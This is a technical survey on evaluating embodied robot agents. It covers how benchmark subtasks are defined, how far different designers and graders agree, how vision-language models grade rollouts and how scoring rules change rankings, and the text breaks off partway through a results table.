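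Recent model judges agree with people much more often than GPT-4V did in 2023, although the best evidence comes from design tasks without a robot. In *BrickBench* (2026), where agents design models out of toy bricks, a vision-language model and 102 human raters ranked 34 of 36 pairs of agents in the same order. In *4DCodeBench* (2026), where models recreate moving 3D scenes, the judge agreed with people on 89.3% of single comparisons, close to the 92.1% agreement between people.

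Close contests remain difficult to judge. The judge in *4DCodeBench* agreed with people hardly more often than chance when the two models were within 50 Elo points of each other. Some disagreement is unavoidable in that range, since a model with a 50-point lead is expected to win only about 57% of comparisons. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of 3D modeling, the best judge matched the majority of three reviewers in 83% of cases overall, but in 69% when the two results had similar scores. For every judge tested, scores for broad dimensions matched the reviewers' preferences better than rubric scores did.

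## Whether two people would write the same subtasks

Most embodied benchmarks score robots against a list of subtasks that a single team wrote. If another team would have written a different list, part of each score reflects who wrote the list rather than what the robot did. Designers don't need to write subtasks if they compare two finished attempts instead.

Two people can grade the same subtasks identically and still write different subtasks for the same task. Two graders may agree that a robot that dropped the can in the hall failed "carry it to the study", but their agreement doesn't show that carrying should be a subtask, or that it should count as much as opening the fridge. *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial intelligence in embodied agents, measures how well three annotators agree when they apply nine criteria to recorded rollouts. Even perfect agreement would not show that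 other designers would have chosen the same nine criteria.

### Four ways for two lists to differ

Designers who split the same instruction into subtasks can disagree about which outcomes count, how finely to divide the task, what order to require and which subtasks are mandatory. All four disagreements can arise in the cold-drink task.

| Disagreement | One designer | Another designer | A rollout they score differently |
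|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes count | Only the drink matters | The fridge must also be shut | The robot delivers a can and leaves the fridge open |
| How finely to cut | "Fetch a can" is one subtask | Opening the fridge, grasping a can and lifting it out are three | The robot opens the fridge but can't grasp a can |
| What order to require | The robot must ask what the person wants before it goes to the kitchen | The robot may ask at any time | The robot brings two cans and lets the person choose |
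| Which subtasks are compulsory | Asking earns a bonus point | A rollout fails if the robot doesn't ask | The robot guesses the right drink |

Cutting more finely changes only the partial credit, but the other three disagreements can turn a success into a failure.

Two designers can divide the same task more or less finely without either making a mistake. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a task has no universally appropriate depth of decomposition. The survey is about how agents plan, but the same holds for scoring, because an engineer repairing a gripper needs finer subtasks than a customer choosing a robot.

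### Measuring agreement between authors

Suppose two designers, Ana and Ben, each write four subtasks for the cold drink without seeing the other's list.

- Ana writes: open the fridge, grasp a can, carry it to the study, set it within reach.
- Ben writes: ask what the person would like, bring a cold drink to the study, set it within reach, shut the fridge.

The first step is to match the subtasks, and one possible rule is that two match if the same event completes both. Ana's "carry it to the study" then matches Ben's "bring a cold drink to the study", and "set it within reach" is on both lists. Together the lists contain six different subtasks, two of them shared, so the agreement is 2/6, or 33%. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* describes this kind of measure, called any-2 agreement, which Hertzum and Jacobsen developed in 2003 to compare the usability problems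 that different evaluators found.

Some agreement may be due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, but it requires a fixed set of items that both people label. A third person could collect 20 candidate subtasks and have Ana and Ben mark each one as necessary or unnecessary:

| | Ben: necessary | Ben: unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: necessary** | 8 | 4 |
| **Ana: unnecessary** | 2 | 6 |

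They agree on 14 of the 20 candidates, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.70. Ana marks 60% as necessary and Ben marks 50%. If they had marked candidates at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a share $p_e = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40.$$

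A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. But kappa depends on which candidates are included. If the third person adds 20 absurd candidates, such as "water the plants", and Ana and Ben reject them all, observed agreement rises to 0.85, chance agreement to 0.60 and kappa to 0.63, although neither designer has changed any earlier answers. Any-2 agreement stays at 8/14, or 57%, because it leaves out candidates that both reject. Hertzum and Jacobsen also considered kappa and found it unsuitable for their evaluators' lists.

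Researchers can combine the two approaches by matching items first and then computing kappa for the labels on the matched ones. *BenchTrace* (2026) does this for two language models that marked where agents had gone wrong in six environments, including text games and web shopping. Two marked failures matched if they shared at least half of all the steps they covered between them. The F1 score for these matches ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 out of 1, and kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. Both models had seen the same draft annotation, which probably made their answers more alike than those of independent authors would be.

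The last step is to score the same rollouts under each list. Suppose one robot brings a can to the study without asking, drops it out of reach and leaves the fridge open. Another asks what the person wants, opens the fridge, fails to grasp anything and shuts the door.

| | Ana's list | Ben's list |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that drops the can in the study | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Robot that asks but fetches nothing | 1/4 | 2/4 |

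The ranking reverses between the two lists. With more agents, researchers can count how many pairs keep the same order under both. This count matters more than kappa to anyone who uses the ranking, because low agreement does little harm if the order stays the same, while a single disputed subtask can change the order of two agents with close scores. Rescoring requires recorded trajectories, as does an audit for false negatives.

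### Direct evidence from robot tasks

Embodied benchmarks offer very little direct evidence on this question. MineExplorer's reviewers accepted or rejected finished tasks but did not write their own versions, and DynSTEER's comparison of generated and expert graphs used software tasks. The closest to a direct measurement is in *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026), and it covers only the first step of a task. Three people from outside the research team answered questions about 300 items from a benchmark of robot-arm instructions, without seeing the benchmark's own answers. *STAGE* reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

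| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Majority gave the benchmark's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the robot carry out the instruction? | 96% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Which target does it mean? | 99% | 0.98 | 99.7% |
| What is the first required subgoal? | 69% | 0.52 | 77% |
| What should the robot decide to do? | 98% | 0.92 | 100% |

The annotators nearly always agreed about what the instruction referred to, but they agreed much less about how to begin. In almost a quarter of items, the majority did not choose the benchmark's first subgoal. Jin and colleagues note that breaking a task into steps is more ambiguous than identifying a target. A full list of subtasks for a household chore leaves more room for disagreement than a single first step.

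Other evidence comes from language models that write scoring criteria. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from the company Holiday Robotics, presents simulated factory tasks and a system in which a model reads an instruction and proposes how to score the task. The researchers tested four models on one task, in which a robot moves a plastic tote from a pallet to a running conveyor and places it upright. Each model wrote three sets of criteria, and the researchers applied every set to the same 15 recordings, four of successes and eleven of failures.

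Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each wrote criteria that passed every success but also 3 of 33 failures. GPT-6 Luna's criteria rejected every failure and every success. If the 15 recordings were one robot's rollouts, its true success rate would be 27%. The measured rate would average 33% under the first three models' criteria and would be zero under GPT-6 Luna's.

The errors came from conditions that the models had added and from an ambiguous instruction, which doesn't specify whether the job is complete when the tote is on the belt or when it enters an X-ray machine further along. In a second version of the test, the models could first ask a simulated user about these points. Every usable set of criteria then gave the right verdict on every recording. The models agreed because they all had the same interpretation of the task, so much of the original disagreement was about what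 the person intended, not how to write a check. The evidence covers only one task and 15 recordings, and the second version also added a review of the proposals, which may have helped.

When no questions were asked, feedback from automated tests raised the number of accepted sets of criteria from 6 of 12 to all 12, but corrected none of the wrong verdicts. The tests could detect a job that completed before the robot had moved, but not a misreading of the instruction.

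Holiday Robotics also had three models judge generated scenes and generated scoring criteria, each from three professional points of view. One question was whether the criteria covered "every allowed route to success". The paper describes agreement between the judges as modest in its results for the scenes, so this is only indirect evidence that models would disagree about missing routes.

### What neighboring fields have measured

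Analysts in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long broken jobs into parts using hierarchical task analysis. According to *Hierarchical task analysis* (Annett, 2003), the analyst divides a task into subtasks "to any desired level of detail". Each subtask has a goal, the conditions that activate it, the actions it requires and the feedback that shows it is complete. A plan describes how the subtasks fit together, so their order is explicit, but the analyst chooses how finely to divide the task.

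Analysts can agree closely when they study an established procedure. Three surgeons who independently broke down the same operations reached a mean agreement coefficient of 0.89 on the subtasks. But surgeons share a professional vocabulary for the steps of an operation, so this level of agreement may not extend to tasks with no standard procedure, such as tidying a living room.

People without such training vary much more. In *IBES*, Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013) had 20 students turn two videos into step-by-step instructions, which is close to what a benchmark designer does. The students wrote between 2 and 13 steps for a 72-second video of someone replacing the memory in a notebook computer, and between 5 and 16 for a pump assembly lasting just over three minutes.

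Most of the examples that Mura and colleagues describe are differences in how finely the students divided the task. For the notebook, at least half the students included each of these seven steps: turn it over, unscrew the cover, remove the cover, insert the memory, put the cover back, screw it down and turn the notebook back. Five students merged putting the cover back and screwing it down into "closing the cover". Others gave each screw its own step.

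Merging steps in this way can hide a difference between robots. If one robot stops after inserting the memory and another also puts the cover back without screwing it down, they score 4/7 and 5/7 on the seven-step list. Both score 3/5 on a five-step list that treats "open the cover" and "close the cover" as single steps.

Psychologists have studied a similar question, how people divide continuous activity into events, which they call event segmentation. Bezdek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *The multi-angle extended three-dimensional activities (META) stimulus set*, showed participants 150 videos of people making breakfast, exercising, cleaning a room or grooming. Participants pressed a key whenever they judged that one meaningful unit of activity had ended and another had begun. Some marked the smallest meaningful units, which had a median length of 23 seconds, and others marked the largest,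 which had a median length of 59 seconds.

The researchers divided each video into one-second intervals and compared each person's key presses with everyone else's. They scored agreement on a scale from the worst to the best match possible for the number of boundaries that person marked. Agreement averaged 0.51 for small units and 0.41 for large ones, clearly higher than the chance level they estimated by shuffling the order of each person's units while keeping their lengths. People see some of the same structure in everyday activity, but writing only large subtasks would not guarantee agreement.

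These scores also leave out some of the variation in how finely people divided the videos. Participants who marked too few boundaries in a practice video received a message giving the typical number. Bezdek and colleagues also excluded sessions with less than a third or more than three times the median number of boundaries, although they found the same pattern with those sessions included.

Annotators disagree about when actions start and end, even when someone else has chosen and named the actions. Researchers often measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the time that both annotators marked divided by the time that either marked. If one marks seconds 0 to 10 and the other seconds 2 to 12, the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. When crowd workers marked actions again for *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (2017), their average IoU with the original labels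 was 0.73 in one dataset and 0.59 in another. Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.63 between annotators of first-person videos in *Trespassing the Boundaries* (2017). In existing labels for "cut pepper", they found a 3-second segment that covered a single slice and an 80-second segment that covered the whole pepper.

*When Did It Happen?* (Ignat et al., 2022) reports high agreement, which is compatible with these findings because it measured agreement differently. Two of its authors marked the start and end times of named actions in online videos and reached between 0.78 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient. They computed alpha from the distances between the marked times across a whole video. A difference of two seconds is small on that scale, yet it can halve the IoU of a four-second action.

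Timing matters less for a milestone such as "the can is on the desk", because a program can check it without deciding when the robot began to put the can down. Experts who divided a figure-skating routine into actions agreed more closely on when each action reached its goal than on when it began. Timing matters more when an annotator has to decide which stage failed. If a can slips as the robot lifts it, one annotator may call this a failed grasp and another a failed carry.

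These studies probably overestimate how much two people would agree when writing a benchmark's subtasks. The students and the viewers all watched one completed performance, so they did not have to decide what would count as success or which other routes to allow. A benchmark designer usually has to decide both from a sentence describing the task.

### Rules, reviewers and unusual successes

A written rule can set how finely annotators divide a task. In *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), a benchmark of exploration and interaction, annotators combine requirements that define a single outcome into one subtask and list independently required outcomes as separate subtasks. Reaching a hospital, finding a particular character and getting information from that character therefore count as one subtask. Under the same rule, Ana's four subtasks would become one, since opening, grasping and carrying all help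 put a drink within reach. The rule makes different people's lists more alike, but it discards the stages that show where a robot failed. It also can't determine whether Ben is right to require a shut fridge.

Other rules set where splitting stops. *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, an analysis of nurses' work, aimed for 3 to 10 subgoals under each goal. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, a study of a robot that helped people with severe motor impairments, split activities such as eating yogurt until it reached movements that the robot recorded automatically. This stopping point is convenient because it doesn't depend on the analyst's taste, but another robot may record different movements.

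Moltisanti and colleagues are among the few who have measured the effect of a rule, though theirs concerned timing, not the choice of subtasks. When annotators followed a definition based on the phases of an action, the average IoU rose from 0.63 to 0.83. Crowd workers who labeled two of the actions improved only marginally, so a rule may need training and worked examples to be effective.

A second reviewer can catch impossible or duplicated subtasks, but someone who starts from Ana's list may never think of asking the person. Having both people write their lists separately and then reconcile them is more informative. For *A New Multi-Domain Benchmark for Micro-Action Recognition and Detection* (2026), two annotators labeled each video independently before a senior annotator resolved their differences. In the home-robot study, the researchers discussed the labels until they and the participant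 agreed. Including the participant makes sense because the person who gave an instruction knows best which outcomes matter. Benchmark designers should also publish how closely the lists agreed before the discussion, since the final consensus doesn't show this.

With several independent lists, designers can report how much the scores depend on who wrote the list. *VABench* does something similar with annotators' judgments. It recalculates the results under a strict rule, which requires all three annotators to credit a criterion, and a permissive rule, which requires only one. For subtasks, the strict list would contain those that every author wrote, and the permissive list those that at least one author wrote. On the strict list, which has the two subtasks that Ana and Ben share, the robot that dropped the can in the study scores 1/2 and the robot that fetched nothing scores 0/2. On the permissive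 list, which has all six subtasks, both score 3/6, so the first robot leads only on the strict list.

A majority vote among several authors is riskier when the authors are language models, because they can make the same mistake. In the tote test, criteria written by three of the four models wrongly passed some failures, so a majority vote could have kept the error.

Testing the criteria on unusual successes is the most direct way to find false negatives. Holiday Robotics tested the scoring of six factory tasks on 32 scripted trajectories with known outcomes, among other checks. The tests exposed false job starts while the robot was carrying objects, and the researchers corrected them. But a designer who writes the test trajectories will mostly include routes they already had in mind. For the drink task, it would be better to have several people who haven't seen the list deliver a cold drink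 in as many ways as they can, then score the recordings. If one of them brings iced water from the tap and Ana's list gives it zero, she can correct the list before any robot loses points.

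## How reliably people and models grade subtasks

A grader has to decide which of a benchmark's subtasks each rollout completed. Two people who accept the same list of subtasks can disagree about this, and both can be wrong. For example, a grader may look away during the half second when a can slips, or the robot's arm may hide the can from the camera.

### Three evaluators per trial

A common precaution is to have several people grade each rollout. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 18 tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen, on real two-armed robots. Each policy gets ten rollouts per task. Three evaluators independently score a video of each rollout without knowing which policy they are watching, based on the intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. The rollout's score is the average of their three scores. For official leaderboard entries,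 the organizers publish the videos and the evaluators' scores, and teams can appeal them.

Averaging the three evaluators' scores reduces the effect of one person's slip, but not of a mistake they all make. If no camera shows whether a charger is fully in its socket, they may all guess the same way. The organizers also filter out samples whose scores differ widely. This removes some scoring blunders, but people tend to disagree most about borderline rollouts, so the filter may remove more near-misses than clear failures. Publishing the number of samples removed for each policy would show whether this matters.

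Chen and colleagues measured repeatability by running the whole test three times for three policies. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, but it reached 23.1 points on single tasks. These figures combine variation in the robot's behavior with variation in grading, so they do not show how often the evaluators agreed. An evaluator who was equally lenient in all three rounds would not affect them. The published scores of individual evaluators are better data on agreement.

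### Labels from a model, checked by people

Three evaluators per video are expensive, and *RoboGrade* takes a cheaper approach in which a model labels every rollout and people check about half of them. Its 2,301 recordings come from 23 sources with different definitions of success. One source can mark a rollout as an error because the robot dropped something, even if it then finished the task. Another can count a goal as reached even if the robot later undid it. The researchers relabeled everything under one set of rules:

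1. They grouped recordings that had the same instruction and a similar opening scene. For each group, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote one list of subtasks, using the instruction and the opening frames of up to four recordings.
2. The model marked which subtasks each rollout achieved.
3. In a separate pass, the model judged whether the task was complete and listed harmful events and retries. It could request close-ups or extra frames, and it requested extra frames for 60% of rollouts.
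4. The researchers flagged a rollout for human review if the model was unsure, if a label contradicted the source's own label, or if the two passes contradicted each other. An example of the last case is a rollout with every subtask achieved but the task marked incomplete.

People reviewed 756 flagged rollouts and a random sample of 400 others. They changed the completion label in 27% of the flagged rollouts, so flagging was a good way to find doubtful cases. They accepted 90% of the random sample without changing any label. If the same rate holds for the 1,145 rollouts that nobody reviewed, about 115 of them, or 5% of the benchmark, still have at least one wrong label. The real number may be higher, because the reviewers could see the model's labels and may have accepted some plausible mistakes.

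### A score for execution quality

The researchers combine these labels into the Robotic Execution Quality Score (REQS), which runs from 0 to 5:

$$\text{REQS} = B - H - R - U$$

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| $B$, base score | 5 if the task is complete, otherwise 4 times the fraction of subtasks achieved |
| $H$, worst harm | 0 for none, 0.5 for minor harm such as a bump, 2 for severe harm such as damage |
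| $R$, retries | 0 for none, 0.5 for one or two, 1 for three or more |
| $U$, unrecoverable failure | 1 if the robot could no longer finish without a person changing the scene, otherwise 0 |

The score is at least 1 if the robot completed the task or any subtask. In one worked example, a robot has to pick up and place three rings, which makes six subtasks. It places two rings and then drops the third.

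| What happens to the third ring | Calculation | REQS |
|---|---|---|
| It lands on the table, and the robot picks it up again and places it | 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 4 |
| It lands on the table, and the robot does not place it | 4 × 5/6 − 0.5 | 2.83 |
| It falls off the table, out of reach | 4 × 5/6 − 2 − 1 = 0.33, raised to the minimum | 1 |

In the last two rows the robot achieved five of six subtasks, so both would have the same subtask completion rate. REQS separates them because a person has to fetch the ring in only one of them. But taking the minimum discards some information. A robot that picks up one ring and then stops also scores 1, although it did far less than the robot that placed two.

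REQS can also rank a failure above a success. A robot that places all three rings but breaks something and needs three retries scores 2, less than the robot that leaves one ring on the table. This ranking may suit a robot handling glassware but not one sorting scrap. The researchers set the weights using people's feedback on sample scores and note that other applications may need different weights.

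To test the score, two reviewers who had not helped set the weights compared 200 pairs of rollouts, each pair from the same task and setup. They saw only the instruction and the videos. REQS agreed with their preferences 80% of the time on average. The reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time, so no score could match both on every pair. If we assume that each pair has a better rollout and that the reviewers make independent mistakes, each reviewer picks it about 94% of the time and REQS about 84%.

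Some of the disagreements arose because reviewers overlooked a brief retry or a harmful event. Others arose because people cared about speed, which REQS does not measure directly.

The researchers also used REQS to choose training data for a simulated robot that puts objects in a basket. With the smallest training set, a policy trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations caused harm in 31.9% of test rollouts, compared with 40.1% for a policy trained on randomly chosen successful demonstrations. The simulator supplied the labels, so the result supports the scoring formula but doesn't show how reliably people or models can grade a video.

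### What subtask progress misses

A separate comparison with the pairwise preferences in RoboArena shows where the score works less well.

| Outcome of the two rollouts | Evaluator's verdict | How often REQS matched it |
|---|---|---|
| One succeeded, one failed | Either | 91% |
| Both failed | Tie | 85% |
| Both failed | Preferred one | 45% |
| Both succeeded | Equivalent | 35% |

REQS can also give two rollouts the same score, so the 45% is not worse than a coin toss. In some of the mismatches, neither robot had completed a subtask. Evaluators sometimes preferred the robot that had reached for the correct object, though both scored zero on the checklist. In the cold-drink task, a robot that reaches for the can and misses would get the same score as one that reaches for the milk.

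Adding "reaches for the correct object" to the list would give these two robots different scores. But it would also give the early stages more weight, as splitting "open the fridge" into three checks did.

A smaller experiment had similar results. One person ranked 10 to 15 rollouts of each of three tasks from best to worst, and the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to calculate how well different measures reproduced that order. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Over all rollouts, REQS reached 0.86, largely because it puts successes above most failures, as the reviewer did. Among failures alone, subtask progress reached 0.45 and REQS only 0.34, so the deductions made the match slightly worse. Progress cannot rank the successes, because the robot finished the task in all of them. The number of retries matched the reviewer's order of successes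 best, at 0.78.

These correlations come from one reviewer and three tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Both comparisons suggest that subtask progress is a reasonable but rough guide to which of two failures is better, but that it doesn't help rank two successes. People also do not apply a fixed penalty for clumsiness. The reviewer who had to rank successes seems to have relied on retries, but RoboArena's evaluators, who could call two rollouts equivalent, often ignored retries and minor harm. A benchmark can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting progress, harm and retries in separate columns.

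### Giving a model the list of subtasks

Vision-language models, which take images or video with text and answer in text, can grade far more rollouts than people can. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) describes a simple design called StepEval. For a water-pouring task, the researcher lists the subtasks in order: pick up the cup, align it over the bowl, pour the water and put the cup down. The model receives this list with frames from one or more cameras and answers yes or no for each subtask. An answer of yes, yes, no, yes means only the pouring failed. Researchers can also ask about each subtask separately and show only the relevant frames.

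StepEval reports a success rate for each subtask over all rollouts. ElMallah and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an earlier study of a pancake-flipping robot. The robot succeeded in only 17% of its attempts, but it always picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake. It failed only when putting the pancake on a plate. StepEval is a blueprint, and its accuracy has not been measured.

*RoboGrade* tested eleven models on this kind of grading. Each received the instruction, the list of subtasks, every camera view and the same grading rules. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because GPT-6.1 Sol helped make the reference labels. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best, with the following results.

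| What the model had to judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the task was complete | 89.7% |
| Whether each subtask was achieved | 85.8% |
| Whether a failed robot could still finish | 65.3% |
| How many retries there were | 58.4% |
| How severe the worst harm was | 57.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each possible answer, so a model cannot do well by always giving the most common one. Claude's overall REQS exactly matched the reference in 58.0% of rollouts, with an average error of 0.49 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched in 54.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight model, matched in 51.8%.

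These figures are low partly because the test is strict. A model had to report when each retry and harmful event began, usually to within three seconds, and any unmatched event made its answer on retries or harm wrong. A model that noticed a drop but put its start four seconds too late got no credit. For a benchmark that needs only subtask results, the 85.8% figure is more relevant.

### Rubrics with fixed score levels

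Models can also grade with tiers of achievement like those in UMI-Bench. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, use rubrics that list several permitted scores for each step and describe what earns each one. NVIDIA uses their system to label training data for robots. Their sample rubric for cutting an apple has three steps:

| Step | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
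| Grasp the apple firmly | 0: did not grasp it | 0.2: touched it but did not grab it | 0.4: grasped it firmly |
| Pick up the knife | 0: did not pick it up | 0.15: grasped it but dropped it | 0.3: picked it up with a secure grip |
| Cut the apple in half | 0: did not cut it | 0.15: cut it partially | 0.3: cut it fully in half |

The model must choose one of the listed values for each step, so it cannot give an intermediate score such as 0.25. The maximum values for the steps add up to 1.

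Leng and colleagues tested models on RubricBench, a set of 40 rollouts from 10 tasks that people had graded with such rubrics. A person controlled the robot remotely in each rollout. The error is the difference between the model's score and the human grader's, added up over the steps. It was 0.036 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.065 for Flora-Rewarder (the researchers' own model), 0.171 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.326 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a rubric like the one for the apple, being one level off on one step adds 0.15 or 0.2 to a rollout's error. GPT-6 Astra's error is therefore equivalent to one such mistake in every four or five rollouts, and Flora-Rewarder's to one in every two or three.

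GPT-6 Astra is evidently a good grader when the rubric explicitly defines the levels, but 40 rollouts are a small sample. The comparison also somewhat favors Flora-Rewarder, which graded each rollout nine times and submitted the most typical answer, while the other models graded once.

Partial credit is harder to assign when nobody defines the levels. On a public benchmark, models gave each of 2,831 rollouts a single score from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success). GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.55 points and Flora-Rewarder's was 0.40. Flora-Rewarder's advantage came from partly completed tasks, while GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate on clear successes and failures. In one rollout, the robot tipped over a bottle but did not knock it off the table. Flora-Rewarder matched the reference score of 3, but GPT-6 Astra gave 1. A written level for "tipped over but still on the table"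 would have removed most of the doubt about the score.

### Where automatic grading fails

Models can easily miss brief events because they do not receive every frame. In the *RoboGrade* test, Claude received 32 evenly spaced frames from each camera. In a one-minute rollout, the frames are about 1.9 seconds apart, so a half-second slip falls between them about three times in four. The model may still notice the result, such as a can on the floor, but not if the robot quickly picks the can up again. Claude correctly classified over 93% of rollouts without harm or without retries, but only 34.1% of those with severe harm or with three or more retries.

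Sometimes a model detects an event but mislabels how serious it is. Leng and colleagues had people label each second of 40 rollouts as normal, suboptimal or a failure. GPT-6 Astra did not label any of the 300 failure seconds as failures. For one of them, it described a part falling onto the table but labeled this suboptimal. Flora-Rewarder found 53% of the failure seconds, but it also labeled about 11% of the normal ones as failures. Because there were 3,942 normal seconds, more than two thirds of its failure labels were false alarms.

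Tasks that involve contact are hard to grade because a camera does not measure force, and a plug that is almost in its socket can look fully inserted. *RoboGrade* reports that an earlier test by members of the same team found models substantially less accurate on tasks with a lot of contact. In RoboGrade, all eleven models had an average error of more than one point on a set of assembly and disassembly recordings. Claude's error was only 0.05 on another assembly set, but 114 of the 117 rollouts in that set were successes, so there were few failures to detect.

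Objects can also be hidden or outside the picture. ElMallah and colleagues point out that one camera angle may not show whether the water went into the bowl. A second camera helps but adds images to each rollout.

Graders also need to know whether a subtask counts if the robot achieved it once or only if the result lasts to the end. *RoboGrade* uses both rules. Lifting a can or pressing a button counts when it happens, even if the robot later drops the can, but a can placed on the desk must still be there in the last frame. Using both rules is sensible, but the prompt for the models under test is less clear. Its first instruction is to mark a subtask as done if it was done at any time in the clip, and its second is that a change to an object must hold. A model that follows only the first instruction would give credit for a can that later rolled off the desk. Writing "at any time" or "at the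 end" next to each subtask would avoid this.

Asking several models does not solve these problems if they make the same mistakes. A vote among the five best graders was 86.0% accurate on subtasks, hardly better than Claude's 85.8%, and it was less accurate than Claude on completion, harm and retries. All five misjudged 63 of the 132 rollouts with severe harm.

### How grading errors accumulate

Small error rates on individual subtasks add up to a large error rate for full success, as with OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints. ElMallah and colleagues therefore measure both the accuracy on each subtask and the share of rollouts in which every subtask is graded correctly. If errors are independent, a grader that is 95% accurate on each of eight subtasks gets all eight right in 66% of rollouts ($0.95^8$).

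The effect on a benchmark depends on the direction of the errors. Claude's results in *RoboGrade* imply that it recognized about 94% of achieved subtasks and failed to reject about 22.5% of unachieved ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in half of its rollouts and fails only at the last subtask in the other half. A benchmark counts a rollout as a full success if the grader passes every subtask. With Claude's error rates, and treating each unachieved subtask it failed to reject as a pass, the results would be:

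| | 2 subtasks | 4 subtasks | 8 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts that pass | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| Failed rollouts that pass | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Measured success rate (true rate 50%) | 55% | 48% | 38% |
| Measured subtask completion rate | 76% | 85% | 90% |
| True subtask completion rate | 75% | 88% | 94% |

With four subtasks, the measured success rate is nearly right, but only because wrong passes and wrong failures almost cancel. With eight, it is 12 points too low. The subtask completion rate is never off by more than about four points. Real errors are less independent than these figures assume, since a grader that overlooks a grasp may also reject the steps that follow it. The errors are then concentrated in fewer rollouts, so the measured success rate is less distorted.

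It is safer to ask the grader directly whether the whole task is complete. When asked this way, Claude recognized about 95% of successful rollouts, regardless of how many subtasks they had. If the direct answer contradicts the subtask grades, a person can review the rollout, as *RoboGrade*'s reviewers did.

Direct questions still produce errors, which inflate the scores of weak policies. Claude failed to recognize 16% of failed rollouts as failures. If it passes all of these and 95% of successful rollouts, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would score 24% ($0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.16 \times 0.90$), and one with a true rate of 90% would score 87%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 80 points to 63.

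Rankings can be accurate even when individual grades are not. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, grade 4,186 videos from 0 to 5. A video model generated the videos to predict how eight robot policies would behave. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard. With about 500 videos per policy, random errors largely average out. The result does not show how often GPT-4o graded a single video correctly, and a grader that was more lenient towards one policy's style of movement could still rank the policies in the wrong order.

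If people grade a sample of the same rollouts, researchers can correct the measured success rate. Let $m$ be the measured rate, $t$ the share of true successes that the grader passes and $f$ the share of true failures that it passes. The true rate is then

$$s = \frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

For the weak policy above, this gives $(0.24 - 0.16)/(0.95 - 0.16)$, or 10%. But $t$ and $f$ have to be measured on the same kind of task as the policy's success rate. On one set of *RoboGrade* recordings, in which robots move packages between bins, the five best models all passed 21 of the 33 failed rollouts, or 64%. A policy that never succeeded there would have a measured success rate of at least 64%, and correcting this with the benchmark-wide 16% would still give about 60%.

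## How the scoring rule changes what a benchmark shows

Even when every subtask is graded correctly, a benchmark's conclusions depend on how its designers turn the grades into scores. EmbodiedExploreBench is a good case for studying this because its designers report both full success and subtask completion for 12 models and examine why the models fail. The benchmark, presented in *EmbodiedExploreGym*, has 307 tasks in 11 simulated places, including a hospital, a supermarket and a village. In a typical task, the agent asks a clerk what to inspect, finds the right objects and reports what it saw to someone else. Software tools handle the walking, so the tasks mainly test planning, exploration and memory. Each model gets one attempt at each task, with at most 100 decisions.

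### How the designers cut the tasks

Annotators split each task by hand into 2 to 11 subtasks, with an average of 4.72. Besides merging requirements that define a single outcome, they follow rules for several cases that often cause doubt:

- All the facts required about one object form one subtask, so a mistake about a bench doesn't cost the agent credit for describing a canopy.
- A required order is a condition on the subtasks it affects or on the whole task, and earns no point of its own.
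- Each subtask specifies which evidence counts. If the agent has to report facts to a person, only its last successful report to that person counts, and the grader may not piece an answer together from several messages.

Every subtask is worth one point. Programs check events and positions in the log, and the model Qwen3.8-Max judges the text of answers and reports. Both Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra, which designed the tasks, are among the 12 models under test.

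Two reviewers checked the lists for missing outcomes, uneven division and criteria that could not be judged from the evidence. They worked from finished lists, and the paper reports no agreement coefficient.

These rules affect how much credit a failed attempt can earn. If every successful run completed all its subtasks, Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model, completed about 57% of the subtasks in the route-following tasks it failed, but only 6% in the visual search tasks it failed. One likely reason is that finding a person and getting information from them count as a single outcome, so an agent that finds the right person but never gets close enough to talk earns nothing. An agent following a route, by contrast, gets credit for the stops it reached.

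### Two rankings of the same runs

The table shows the six models with the highest success rates. Qwen3.8-Max tied with GPT-6 Sol for sixth place. The last column is calculated from the published rates under the same assumption about successful runs.

| | Tasks completed | Success rate | Subtask completion rate | Subtasks completed in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 67.4% | 78.9% | 35% |
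| GPT-6.1 Sol | 195 | 63.5% | 74.1% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 191 | 62.2% | 76.8% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 185 | 60.3% | 70.3% | 25% |
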